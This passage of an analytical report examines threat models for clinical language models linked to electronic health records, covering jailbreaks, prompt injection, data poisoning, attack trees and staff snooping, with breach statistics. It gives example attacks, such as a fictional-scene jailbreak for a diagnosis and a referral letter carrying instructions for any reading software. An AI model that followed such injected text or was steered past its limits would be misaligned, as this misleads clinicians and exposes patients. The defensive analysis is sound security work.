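# Realistic adversaries for language models in clinical systems

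## Language models in hospitals and how they can be attacked

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Hospitals and telehealth companies now connect these models to the electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores patients' charts and that staff use to order drugs and tests. A clinical model is a language model connected to an EHR, whether staff or patients use it. It can save clinicians time on tasks such as reading years of notes before an appointment. It also gives people with some access to a hospital's systems a new way to request things the hospital does not permit, and gives outsiders a new place to put text that the hospital's software will read.

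Security specialists use a threat model to describe who might attack a system, what they want, what access and skill they have, and what would stop them. For a clinical language model, the risks depend largely on who types into it, what data it reads, what it can change and whose permissions it uses. These differ considerably between an assistant for doctors, a chatbot for patients, a prescription service and an agent that works across several systems.

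### Four kinds of deployment

An EHR assistant answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an EHR assistant run by Duke University Health System in North Carolina. A physician opens a chart, types a request, such as to summarise the admission, and receives an answer that links each claim to the note or test result behind it. Scout searches clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks, each on a single chart, on the records of 37,002 patients.

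Hospitals can also get the connection from an AI company. In September 2026 OpenAI began offering a link between ChatGPT and Epic, a widely used American EHR. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the launch partners. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account, and the connection is read-only, so it cannot update a chart, place an order or message a patient. Users can ask about a patient by name or record number, and the plugin returns data only if their own Epic accounts could open that chart. Clinicians therefore get faster access to the records they could already open, but no access to others.

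Patient-facing chatbots take typed messages from patients inside the web portal where they read their results and messages. Epic makes one called Emmie. The Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* reports that Sutter Health in California and Reid Health in Indiana and Ohio have introduced Emmie, while Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut uses a chatbot from the company K Health. Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a page of answers for patients, explains that the chatbot can access only what the signed-in person can already view in the portal. That includes another patient's account if the person has proxy access to it, as a parent may have for a child. Sutter's version cannot add to the medical record, book or cancel appointments, or write to the care team, though a separate version for billing can take payments and set up payment plans.

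Such chatbots vary in what they can do, however. The version of Emmie described in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* can put a patient in the queue for a telehealth visit. Care teams cannot read the transcripts, which protects patients who want to ask about something embarrassing, but also prevents doctors from noticing from the chat that a patient is trying to get around the chatbot's limits.

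Prescription systems produce drug orders, which are used outside the conversation. Some systems only draft these orders. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes, which a clinician must approve before the medication list changes, so the order is made on the clinician's authority. A renewal service instead takes its requests from patients. In the company Doctronic's Utah pilot, the model works from pharmacy fill records, usually without a full chart, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Physicians review the early requests in each group of medicines. After that, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the system renews prescriptions on its own under an agreement with the state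 and calls a clinician only when its rules require one.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an agent at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They gave it custom tools for querying the hospital's EHR database and let it choose which to use. The model was almost perfect on simple retrieval tasks but had more trouble with complex ones.

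The Keio agent retrieved data, and newer commercial agents also take actions. Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build agents without writing code, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that early adopters are using it ahead of a wide release in 2027. Advocate Health, a large American hospital group, runs autonomous agents for inpatient pharmacy and for preparing infusion patients' charts, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory*. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that in October 2026 Epic added a feature that lets its agents read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

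It can be hard to identify an agent's user, because either a staff member's request or an event in the record may start it. When an event starts it, the agent needs its own account or an employee's. An account with enough access for every task the agent might perform is likely to have more access than any single task requires. Goh and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for permissions and functions beyond what the application strictly needs. Anyone who gains influence over such an agent can use those extra permissions and functions.

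### Ordinary use at a Belgian hospital

Most use of clinical models is ordinary, and any judgement about misuse needs that baseline. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into its Epic system, and Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) recorded how staff used it in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server, and no patient data leave its network.

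When a clinician types a question, the software combines several kinds of information into one text for the model. It includes the date, the hospital's location, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. The software then adds up to 20 documents from the hospital's records, such as clinical notes and radiology reports, until the total reaches 50,000 characters. The clinician can also switch on a regional network through which care providers in Brussels exchange documents, and the software then adds the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other providers. Epic controls access to all patient data. At launch, it issues a temporary access token that limits retrieval according to the user's role, the selected patient and the application's settings. The assistant can therefore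 retrieve only what the clinician could open manually in Epic.

The hospital began with a one-month pilot among 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen of them used the assistant daily, and five gave up after trying it. Together they had 482 conversations with it. Emergency physicians had it summarise a patient's history before a consultation, and geriatricians used it to collect the values they needed for a score of bleeding risk. One physician asked it to explain a patient's falling oxygen level, and it suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

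The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week. People still used it mainly to find and summarize information, and questions about diagnosis and treatment made up a smaller share of use than in the pilot.

| What users asked for | Pilot (482 conversations) | Hospital-wide (14,910 conversations) |
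|---|---|---|
| Specific information from the chart or other sources | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| A summary | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| A draft of a note | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Help with diagnosis or clinical decisions | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Something else | 1.0% | 5.0% |

These categories describe the task but not the reason for it. In the pilot, Griot and colleagues had the model itself sort conversations using the user's first message and an automatically generated title. A request to summarise a neighbour's chart would have been grouped with the other summaries. User feedback would probably not reveal such a request either, since the person who made it has no motive to report it. Staff also gave little feedback, rating fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers once it was in general use. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to sample conversations or use automated checks, although they are more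 concerned with unsafe answers than with improper questions.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain misuse

Goh and colleagues divide the threats to clinical models by when they arise. Before a hospital installs a model, someone may tamper with its training data or internal parameters. Once the model is in use, attackers can target it through its input, without access to how it was made. Staff, patients and most outsiders can carry out only this second kind of attack.

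A jailbreak is a user's attempt to prompt a model into breaking its restrictions. Goh and colleagues list role-play, hypothetical framing and unusual phrasing as common methods. Suppose a hospital has set up its portal chatbot not to diagnose. A patient with a mild rash asks the chatbot to write a television scene in which a doctor looks at exactly this rash and says what it is. The patient is using the story to get a diagnosis that the chatbot would refuse to give if asked directly.

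Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. It is possible because the hospital's instructions, the user's question and the patient's documents all reach the model as text, and current models do not reliably separate the sentences they should follow from those they should only read. In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. For example, a nurse might tell a note-drafting assistant that the hospital's earlier instructions no longer apply and that every note must now end with a weather forecast. The injection has worked if the next draft ends with one.

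Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, and one message can do both. Goh and colleagues treat them as related but distinct, with an injection overriding the instructions of whoever set up the system and a jailbreak working around the model's safeguards. The distinction matters less to a hospital than the fact that, in both cases, the person responsible is at the keyboard, usually under a personal login.

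Duke's information security office looked for such weaknesses before Scout's wide release. Yeh and colleagues report that its testers tried and failed to move data from one patient's record to another, and that Microsoft's monitoring software detected their jailbreak attempts and raised alerts. The testers did get Scout to reveal more of its hidden instructions than Duke intended, but the developers fixed this flaw before the launch.

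An indirect injection arrives in a document or web page, and the user may not know it is there. For example, a referral letter from a physiotherapy clinic might include a line asking any software that reads it to mention the clinic's new opening hours in summaries. If a doctor then asks the assistant to summarise the chart, the opening hours could appear in the summary, and a record of the conversation would show a normal request from an authorised user. Goh and colleagues name imported clinical notes and external documents as places where such text could enter a system connected to the EHR. The Brussels assistant takes in outside documents whenever a clinician switches on the regional network. The possible damage depends on the deployment. A read-only assistant could at worst give a misleading answer or disclose information to someone who should not have it, whereas an agent with permission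 to write could alter a record.

In plain misuse, an authorised user asks for something the model is built to provide but has no proper reason to have it. For example, a nurse who wants to bake a birthday cake for a colleague opens the colleague's chart, which the nurse's login allows, and asks the assistant for the date of birth. The assistant returns it, as it would for a nurse admitting the colleague as a patient. A filter for suspicious wording would not catch the request, because both nurses would word it the same way. The misuse can be detected only with facts from outside the conversation, such as whether the nurse is caring for the colleague. Better resistance to jailbreaks or injections would therefore not prevent it.

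### Privacy law in the United States

In the United States, the nurse's question to the assistant about a colleague could have legal consequences. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its rules govern how health insurers, most care providers and the companies that handle data for them treat patient information. An AI company that processes charts for a hospital is normally one of those companies, and OpenAI instructs hospitals to have the required contract, a business associate agreement, in place before they use its Epic plugin with patient data. Protected health information (PHI) is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person and that one of these organisations holds or transmits. A saved prompt that names a patient can also count as PHI. Accessing, using or disclosing PHI is a breach if the privacy rules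 forbid it and it compromises the information's security or privacy. The organisation must presume that forbidden access was a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised, or unless a narrow exception applies, such as the one for an employee who opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing their job. If the data were not encrypted or destroyed to the government's standard, the organisation must notify the affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also inform the Department of Health and Human Services, at the same time if 500 or more people are affected and otherwise in a yearly report. HIPAA also requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold PHI. The nurse looked up a colleague on purpose and without a work reason, so the good-faith exception would not apply, and the question could be a reportable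 breach even though no information left the hospital.

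## What makes an adversary realistic

An adversary is anyone who knowingly tries to make a system do what its owner does not permit. This includes both a nurse who looks up a colleague's birthday and a criminal group that locks a hospital's files for ransom. They call for different defences because they want different things, start with different access and fear different consequences. A threat model records these differences, and a realistic one also explains why the adversary would bother with the language model.

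### The parts of a threat model

A threat model of a person has six parts. The actor is the person or group, and the goal is what they hope to get. Access is what they can already open or change, and skill is what they know how to do. The required resources are the time, money and effort an attempt takes. The risk of being caught combines the chance of discovery with its consequences, such as dismissal, loss of a professional licence or prosecution.

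| Part | A nurse curious about a colleague | A criminal group seeking a ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One employee | An organised group outside the hospital |
| Goal | A fact about one person | Money |
| Access | Every chart that the nurse's login opens | None at the start |
| Skill | Ordinary use of the EHR | Breaking into networks and moving through them |
| Cost | A minute or less | Sustained work by several people |
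| Risk of being caught | Depends on whether anyone checks the logs, but the nurse could lose the job | The hospital will certainly notice a ransom demand, but police may never reach the group |

*SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy research on language models in healthcare, separates insiders from outsiders and then considers each adversary's incentives, prior knowledge and resources. Nurses and clerks have few resources. Engineers who prepare data for a model have more, because they work with error logs and temporary files in which patients' names may still appear. Ransomware groups and attackers linked to states have the most. Knowledge can make up for a lack of resources, since an employee who knows where a hospital keeps its temporary exports needs little technical skill to find patient data in them.

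Many of the insiders in this review leak data by accident. A nurse might send the next shift a list of patients through an informal channel without removing their names. That is a privacy problem, but the nurse is not an adversary, because an adversary acts knowingly. Training or better software could help the nurse avoid the mistake. Training is less likely to stop an employee who wants to read an ex-partner's chart, because that employee already knows it is against the rules.

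### The easier-route test

The six parts describe a person but do not show whether a language model changes what that person can do. A hospital can find out by checking whether the model lets the person act more easily, more safely or on a larger scale than the route they already have.

A route is easier if it takes less time or skill, safer if it lowers the chance of discovery or the penalty that follows, and larger if it yields more for the same effort, such as a thousand charts instead of one. If the model offers none of these advantages, it adds little to whatever risk the hospital already had.

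An assistant may help the same person with one question and not with another. A nurse who wants a colleague's date of birth can open the chart and read it, so asking an assistant saves almost no effort. If the nurse wants to know whether the colleague ever had a psychiatric admission, the answer may be somewhere in ten years of notes, and the assistant could find it in seconds. The assistant then makes it easier to search a chart the nurse can already open. It would make the search safer for the nurse only if the hospital reviewed the assistant's logs less closely than chart access. It would let the nurse search on a larger scale only if a single request could cover many patients, which Duke's assistant, Scout, does not allow because each task covers one chart.

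For some people the existing route is much harder. A patient at home cannot write a prescription and must persuade a doctor to do so. If a service renews prescriptions without a doctor's review, the patient could try to mislead the service instead, which would be the easier route if the service is easier to mislead than a doctor.

Criminals who use general-purpose AI seem to care more about ease than novelty. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 793 users the company had acted against for malicious hacking-related use between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Verizon counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one such program or none. Most of these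 users were therefore getting help with methods that other criminals had used many times before.

AI assistance did not always produce more break-ins. Phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or install malicious software, accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into an organisation. Yet phishing's share of break-ins in Verizon's breach data had barely changed in several years. The figures on AI-assisted techniques cover only users whom Anthropic detected, and those users used a model as a tool rather than attacking a hospital's model. Verizon also warns that AI is changing fast enough to make the assessment obsolete.

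A weakness of the test is its assumption that people weigh their options. A ransomware group probably does, since it runs something like a business, but a bored employee may not. If a search takes slightly less effort, that could be enough for the employee to act on idle curiosity. Even a slightly easier route therefore deserves attention when the motive is weak.

### How published threat models work

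Most published threat models of clinical language models start from the system rather than the attacker. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi, models a health assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The assistant has a web application, a platform that holds patients' charts, a language model, and an orchestrator, software that plans each task and passes data between the other parts. It also uses outside services, such as a translator and a medical knowledge base.

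Nagaraja and Bahsi first draw a data flow diagram, a map of where information enters the system, moves and is stored. The diagram has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and 33 flows. They then divide it into eight zones, each with a trust boundary around it. They assume components inside a boundary can trust one another and concentrate on data that crosses between zones.

For each element on the map, they work through a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat:

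- Spoofing is pretending to be another person or component.
- Tampering is altering data or software.
- Repudiation is denying an action when no reliable record of it exists.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who should not have it.
- Denial of service is making the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining more permissions than the system's owner granted.

The checklist makes it hard to overlook a component. It also shows when one threat appears in several places. For example, Nagaraja and Bahsi find prompt injection both where the user's text enters the web application and inside the language model. The hospital's security staff can therefore filter the text while the model's developers work on making the model more resistant to injection.

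The method is much less informative about people. A single element on the map, "User", represents both patients and doctors, although a doctor can open thousands of charts and a patient can usually open only one. The paper has only one sentence on employees who misuse their access. Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that the model's answers are trustworthy and leave overreliance on them out of scope.

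### An attack tree for altering care

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) arranges threats into attack trees, because a list does not show how an attacker would combine them. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. The attacker needs only one of the steps joined by "or", but all of those joined by "and". The paper's trees cover three goals: altering care, leaking records and blocking access to records.

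The tree for altering care has five main branches. An attacker could inject instructions into the model's input, take over another person's session, interfere with the orchestrator, tamper with the model itself, or intercept traffic between the user and the web application.

On the injection branch, the attacker must first gain some control over what reaches the model. Any one of five things is enough: a stolen user account, a compromised device, a stolen software key, intercepted traffic, or an authorised user who chooses to misuse the system. The attacker must then enter the instructions directly or place them in something the model will read, such as a knowledge base entry.

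In the branch for tampering with the model, "and" joins the three conditions for corrupting it through its training data. The attacker needs access to that data, a planned round of retraining and weak checks on what goes in. If a hospital never retrains its model, no attacker can use this path, however skilled.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each possible outcome by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For likelihood, they consider how much medical or organisational knowledge an attack needs and how technically difficult it is. When several paths lead to the same outcome, the easiest one guides the score. They publish detailed scores only for altering care:

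| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure carried out | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information mixed into another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The wrong diagnosis ranks highest. It scores 4 for ease of attack, because direct prompt injection needs no medical knowledge or special access, and 5 for potential harm, because a missed stroke or sepsis could kill the patient.

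This likelihood measures how feasible an attack is, but not how many people would want to carry it out. The difference is large for direct injection. A doctor who injects instructions into an assistant mainly corrupts the answer they are about to read, and a patient who does it to a chatbot mainly corrupts the advice they receive. To harm someone else, the attacker needs another person's account, a document that another person's model will read, or an output that goes into a shared chart. Each of these adds a step, and the attacker also needs a reason to want a stranger misdiagnosed.

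The scale's treatment of insiders is also hard to apply to a hospital. A likelihood of 1 means an attack is "extremely unlikely" and requires insider access or rare conditions. But insider access is common in hospitals. At Saint-Luc in Brussels, even students could use the assistant. Nagaraja and Bahsi also don't strictly follow the scale when they rate individual attacks. They rate session takeover at 3 for an outsider who steals access blindly and at 4 for an insider who knows how the sessions work. They leave checks by healthcare and security experts to future work, so the scores are best read as informed judgements.

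### Scores from known software flaws

A companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), describes the trees for all three goals and tries to give the judgements a stronger basis by using scores from public databases of software flaws. The paths to leaking records include taking over a session, recovering another user's data from a shared temporary memory, and questioning a model until it reproduces patient details from its training data. The paths to blocking access include flooding the model with requests, trapping its software in endless tasks, and disabling an outside service it depends on.

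For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published flaw that resembles it and take over its ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rank flaws. The formula for how easily someone could exploit a flaw is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is how close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact. AC is how complex the attack is, PR is what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI is whether another person must do something, such as open a file. Each is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the attack gets harder. For a simple network attack that needs no account and no help from anyone else, the result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89.

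Nagaraja and Bahsi then combine the steps. Where any step is enough, they take the highest score, because an attacker would choose the easiest. Where the attacker needs several steps, they take the lowest, because the hardest step decides whether the attack succeeds. The five ways of controlling the model's input have these scores:

| Way to control what reaches the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|
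| Compromised device | 3.89 |
| Stolen user account | 2.84 |
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 |
| Intercepted traffic | 2.22 |
| Stolen software key | 2.07 |

The highest exploitability score is 3.89. Injecting the instructions also scores 3.89, so the whole attack path does too. Adding 3.60 for the impact on care gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

The order of this table is misleading for a hospital. The malicious authorised user scores lower than the outsider who compromises a device because CVSS counts the need for an account as an obstacle. That is reasonable for an attacker who has no account, but a nurse has one from the first day of work.

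The arithmetic also affects which defences appear worthwhile. Stricter role-based permissions lower the authorised user's score from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path's score stays at 3.89 because the compromised device is still the easiest way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi reasonably conclude that fixing one entrance does little while others stay open. Strengthening all five lowers the path's score to 1.62, while protecting only the model's input lowers it to 2.22. A hospital worried mainly about its own staff would see more value in stricter permissions, since a curious employee who is denied access to a chart would not hack a device to read it.

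Nagaraja and Bahsi consider logging and audit useful but leave them out of the score, reasoning that they help a hospital detect and respond to an attack but do not make a single attempt more difficult. This changes little for an outsider who expects never to face arrest, but for an employee it omits what may be the main deterrent, the chance that someone will read the log.

Many paths across the three goals score at or near 7.5, including some with quite different causes. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the formula gives similar results because they chose high-impact attacks carried out over a network and assumed no defences. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks and recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences. The trees work well for that and for showing engineers which steps several attacks share. But the trees contain no data on how many people attempt these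 attacks, and neither does the database of flaws, whose CVSS ratings describe how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do.

### Poisoning scenarios with no known case

An attack can be possible but very unlikely, as data poisoning shows. In a poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model later makes a particular mistake. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. In these experiments, 100 to 500 planted examples were typically enough to make a model misbehave in at least 60% of the cases that contained the attacker's chosen trigger. The number needed barely changed as the training data grew, so a hospital cannot rely on a large dataset to dilute the bad examples.

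The experiments took place in laboratories, many of them on standard test data unrelated to medicine. Abtahi uses them to construct eight healthcare scenarios. In one, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive causes a pneumonia detector to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. In others, the attacker biases a clinical model towards particular drugs, favours some surgeons in the operating schedule or distorts the allocation of donor organs. Abtahi describes all eight as projections, not documented incidents, and rates the confidence in each. Five get a medium rating, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and three get a low one. None gets a high rating, which would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

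In the most elaborate scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to pose as patients. They book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, which AI scribes, tools that write up consultations from audio, enter in their charts. When the health system later trains its models on those charts, the models learn a false pattern, for example that certain heart symptoms are less serious than they are. Abtahi notes that the scenario has no precedent and estimates that recruitment would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Possible attackers include insurers that want to pay fewer claims, drug companies that want to influence prescribing, rival health systems and ideological groups.

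A company could afford the fake-patient plan, but the plan looks doubtful under the easier-route test. An insurer can already tighten its rules for approving claims, and a drug company can market to doctors. Both routes work sooner and are often legal. The fake-patient plan needs hundreds of people to keep a secret for more than a year, and any of them could expose the company that paid them. It also works only if the health system retrains a model on the right charts and the resulting error happens to benefit the attacker.

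A more plausible attack is one through a supplier, in which someone poisons a medical model at the company that builds it and 50 to 200 institutions then install it. Abtahi points to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered a software company's product and so reached thousands of its customers. That attack is a precedent for reaching many institutions through a supplier, but it did not involve poisoning a clinical model. A state's intelligence service has time, skill and little fear of arrest, and for it a poisoned model could have a much larger effect than an attack on one hospital.

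The lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. Abtahi estimates that discovering an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months and might never happen, partly because the damage could look like ordinary model bias and partly because privacy rules discourage hospitals from comparing records across patients. But if the attacks are that hard to detect, nobody can estimate how often they occur. A hospital that trains its own models has good reason to control who can add to the training data, but much less reason to prioritize fake patients over adversaries that hospitals encounter every week.

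### American breach reports

Breach reports give a rough idea of who those adversaries are. The *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives yearly totals of the breaches reported to HHS. Its figures for 2024 separate large breaches, which affect 500 or more people, from small ones.

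| Reported cause | Large breaches | People affected | Small breaches | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or another IT incident | 534 | 241,582,022 | 885 | 76,693 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 108 | 1,256,501 | 69,773 | 196,567 |
| Theft | 16 | 54,500 | 822 | 49,991 |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 9,809 | 226 | 6,150 |
| Loss | 2 | 5,224 | 2,593 | 11,217 |
| Total | 663 | 242,908,056 | 74,299 | 340,618 |

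Hacking caused 81% of the large breaches and accounted for 99% of the people affected by them. Among the small breaches, 94% involved unauthorised access or disclosure, and hacking caused about 1%. Across both groups, unauthorised access or disclosure made up 93% of reports, but hacking accounted for 99% of the people affected. Whether staff or criminals look like the bigger threat therefore depends on whether we count breaches or the patients affected.

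A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, affected about 192 million people, or 79% of the total for large breaches. Without that attack, hacking would still account for 97% of the people affected, so the conclusion about criminals does not depend on it. The yearly total is a poor measure of the risk to a typical hospital, however, because this one attack makes up most of it. A single breach can dominate the total outside healthcare too. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), one breach at the education company Instructure accounted for 275 million of the 343 million people affected across all American sectors in the first half of 2026.

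The small breaches are harder to interpret. An organisation can select only one cause for each report, and "unauthorised access or disclosure" covers very different events. It includes employees opening the charts of co-workers, relatives and friends, but also a test result sent to the wrong patient or a membership card put in the wrong envelope. In the largest breach in this category in 2024, a contractor accidentally posted patient information on its own website, exposing about 483,000 people, more than a third of everyone affected by large breaches of this type. The 94% figure therefore does not measure snooping, which means opening a patient's record without a work reason or permission.

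Paper was the main location of the information in 44,304 small breaches, or 60%, and a language model connected to the EHR would have made little difference to most of them. The electronic medical record was the main location in 15,209, or 20%, which is the closest available figure for reported misuse of the EHR by staff. The true number could be lower, because some of these reports may be clerical errors. They affected 44,084 people, about three per report, which would fit an employee who looks up a few acquaintances but also a clerk who attaches a document to the wrong patient's file, another error that the HHS Office for Civil Rights lists. The true number could also be higher, because some snooping may be recorded under "other", the category for cases in which an employee took data and the organisation is unsure where the data was at the time.

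HHS opened investigations into all 663 large breaches but only two of the small ones, so the recorded cause of nearly every small breach is whatever the organisation selected on the form.

Many cases of snooping are never reported. A stolen laptop is visibly missing, and a patient who receives someone else's letter may call the hospital, but an employee who reads a neighbour's chart leaves only a log entry among those of everyone who opened a chart that day for a good reason. HHS investigators found organisations that reviewed their logs irregularly, only after an incident or never. Those organisations would find and report few snoopers. A hospital that started checking properly would report more, and could look worse than other hospitals as a result. Similarly, the 9% rise in reports of small breaches in 2024 could mean more misuse, more mistakes or better detection.

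### Why Verizon's figures look different

Verizon's 2026 data and the HHS reports seem to conflict on who is behind healthcare breaches, mainly because they collect different cases. In Verizon's data, outsiders were behind 81% of breaches and insiders behind 19%. In the HHS reports, the great majority of breaches involve unauthorised access or disclosure, mostly inside healthcare organisations.

Verizon analysed 1,438 confirmed healthcare breaches, while HHS received reports of nearly 75,000 from the United States alone. Verizon gets its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, cyber insurers and companies that investigate attacks. A hospital calls such a company when ransomware has shut down its computers, but is unlikely to when a receptionist has read a cousin's chart, which its own privacy office can handle. Verizon's sample is therefore weighted towards serious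 attacks, while the HHS count includes every small mistake that an organisation discovers and reports. Verizon cautions that reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size affect how an industry appears in its data.

The 19% also needs careful reading, because Verizon uses "threat actor" for anyone behind an event, including an employee who leaves sensitive papers in an aeroplane seat pocket. Its insiders therefore include both careless and malicious people. In healthcare, the careless seem to be the larger group. The three most common patterns of healthcare breach are errors, break-ins, which often involve ransomware, and attacks that deceive staff, so deliberate misuse of access is not among them. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on American privacy rules, puts misdelivery at around 40% of the healthcare incidents with a human cause in Verizon's data, and loss at around 25%. Becker's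 Hospital Review gives unencrypted devices as an example of what staff lose.

Verizon's figures on motive have a similar gap. Money was a motive in 99% of healthcare breaches and espionage in 2%, with some overlap, and there is no visible share for curiosity, jealousy or worry about a relative. Someone who misaddresses a letter has no motive, so the 99% presumably covers only breaches in which Verizon could identify a motive. The figure describes criminals well, but it is not evidence that hospital employees snoop for money.

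Verizon's data helps apply the easier-route test to outsiders because it shows the routes they already have. Attackers entered healthcare organisations by exploiting software flaws in 20% of breaches, by phishing in 14% and by abusing passwords or other credentials in 11%. None of these routes requires a clinical model. A criminal group that can already take millions of records from a server needs a good reason to extract them through an assistant that opens one chart at a time. An agent with wide access to many systems could be such a reason.

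Both sources concern information that reached someone who should not have it. They contain almost nothing about clinicians who override drug warnings, patients who persuade a chatbot to ignore its limits or people who obtain controlled drugs by deception, because none of these acts needs to expose anyone's records. Estimates for these groups have to come from other evidence, such as prescribing data and studies of how staff use hospital software. Even for snooping, it is hard to see the effect of language models in the reports. The HHS list of causes has no entry for them, so if an employee used an assistant to read a neighbour's chart, the hospital would probably report unauthorised access to an electronic medical record, as it would if no assistant were involved.

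## Staff who look up records without a reason

Snooping means opening a patient's record without a work reason or permission. It takes no technical skill, because the person's login already opens the chart. Motives in recent British and American cases include curiosity about the news, interest in relatives and colleagues, personal disputes and money. The motive affects whose chart a person opens, how often they return to it and what would deter them.

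NHS England, which leads the National Health Service (NHS) in England, explains what counts as improper access in *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals*. A worker who opens the wrong chart because two patients share a name has done nothing unlawful, as long as they stop reading once they notice. A deliberate attempt to open a forbidden chart is improper even if the system blocks it. NHS England also gives the example of a clinician who opened a chart to treat a patient and later altered it to avoid scrutiny of a decision. That is a serious misuse of access but not snooping, because the clinician had a good reason to open the chart.

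### Patients in the news

In June 2023 a man killed Barnaby Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates in Nottingham and tried to kill three other people. Peart (2025) reported in *Over 90 hospital staff accessed Nottingham attack victims' records* that more than 90 staff at the city's main hospital trust had viewed the victims' records. Some may have had a proper reason. The trust began investigating in early 2025.

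Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust dismissed 11 people, gave 12 a final written warning and gave two a first written warning, according to its first report of results, *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*. They included doctors, nurses and clerical staff. By October 2026 the number of dismissals had reached 15, according to One News Page's *More NHS staff sacked over attacks victims' records* (2026). Carter's *Nottingham University Hospitals dismisses 15 over records access* (2026) attributes all of them to this trust. A second trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare, dismissed three people and warned 14, according to Rothera Bray's *Nottingham Attacks Survivors' Solicitor Responds To Unlawful Access Of Victims' Medical Records* (2026).

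Curiosity is the most likely motive, because so many people in different jobs opened the same few charts. Barnaby Webber's mother called the access "gross voyeurism" in an interview quoted by kmfm, a local radio station. She also said it came to light because the family insisted, not because the trust was diligent. When the trust announced the dismissals, it was still working on a system to monitor access and raise alerts.

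Similar cases followed elsewhere. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) mentions an investigation at a Cambridgeshire hospital, where about 40 staff had opened the records of a seriously injured child. The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a trust in eastern England suspended ten employees or removed them from duty over access to the records of a three-year-old boy who had died.

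In these cases many employees looked at one patient, and each may have looked only once. A hospital usually knows when it is treating someone in the news, so it can watch that person's chart in advance.

### Relatives, colleagues and former partners

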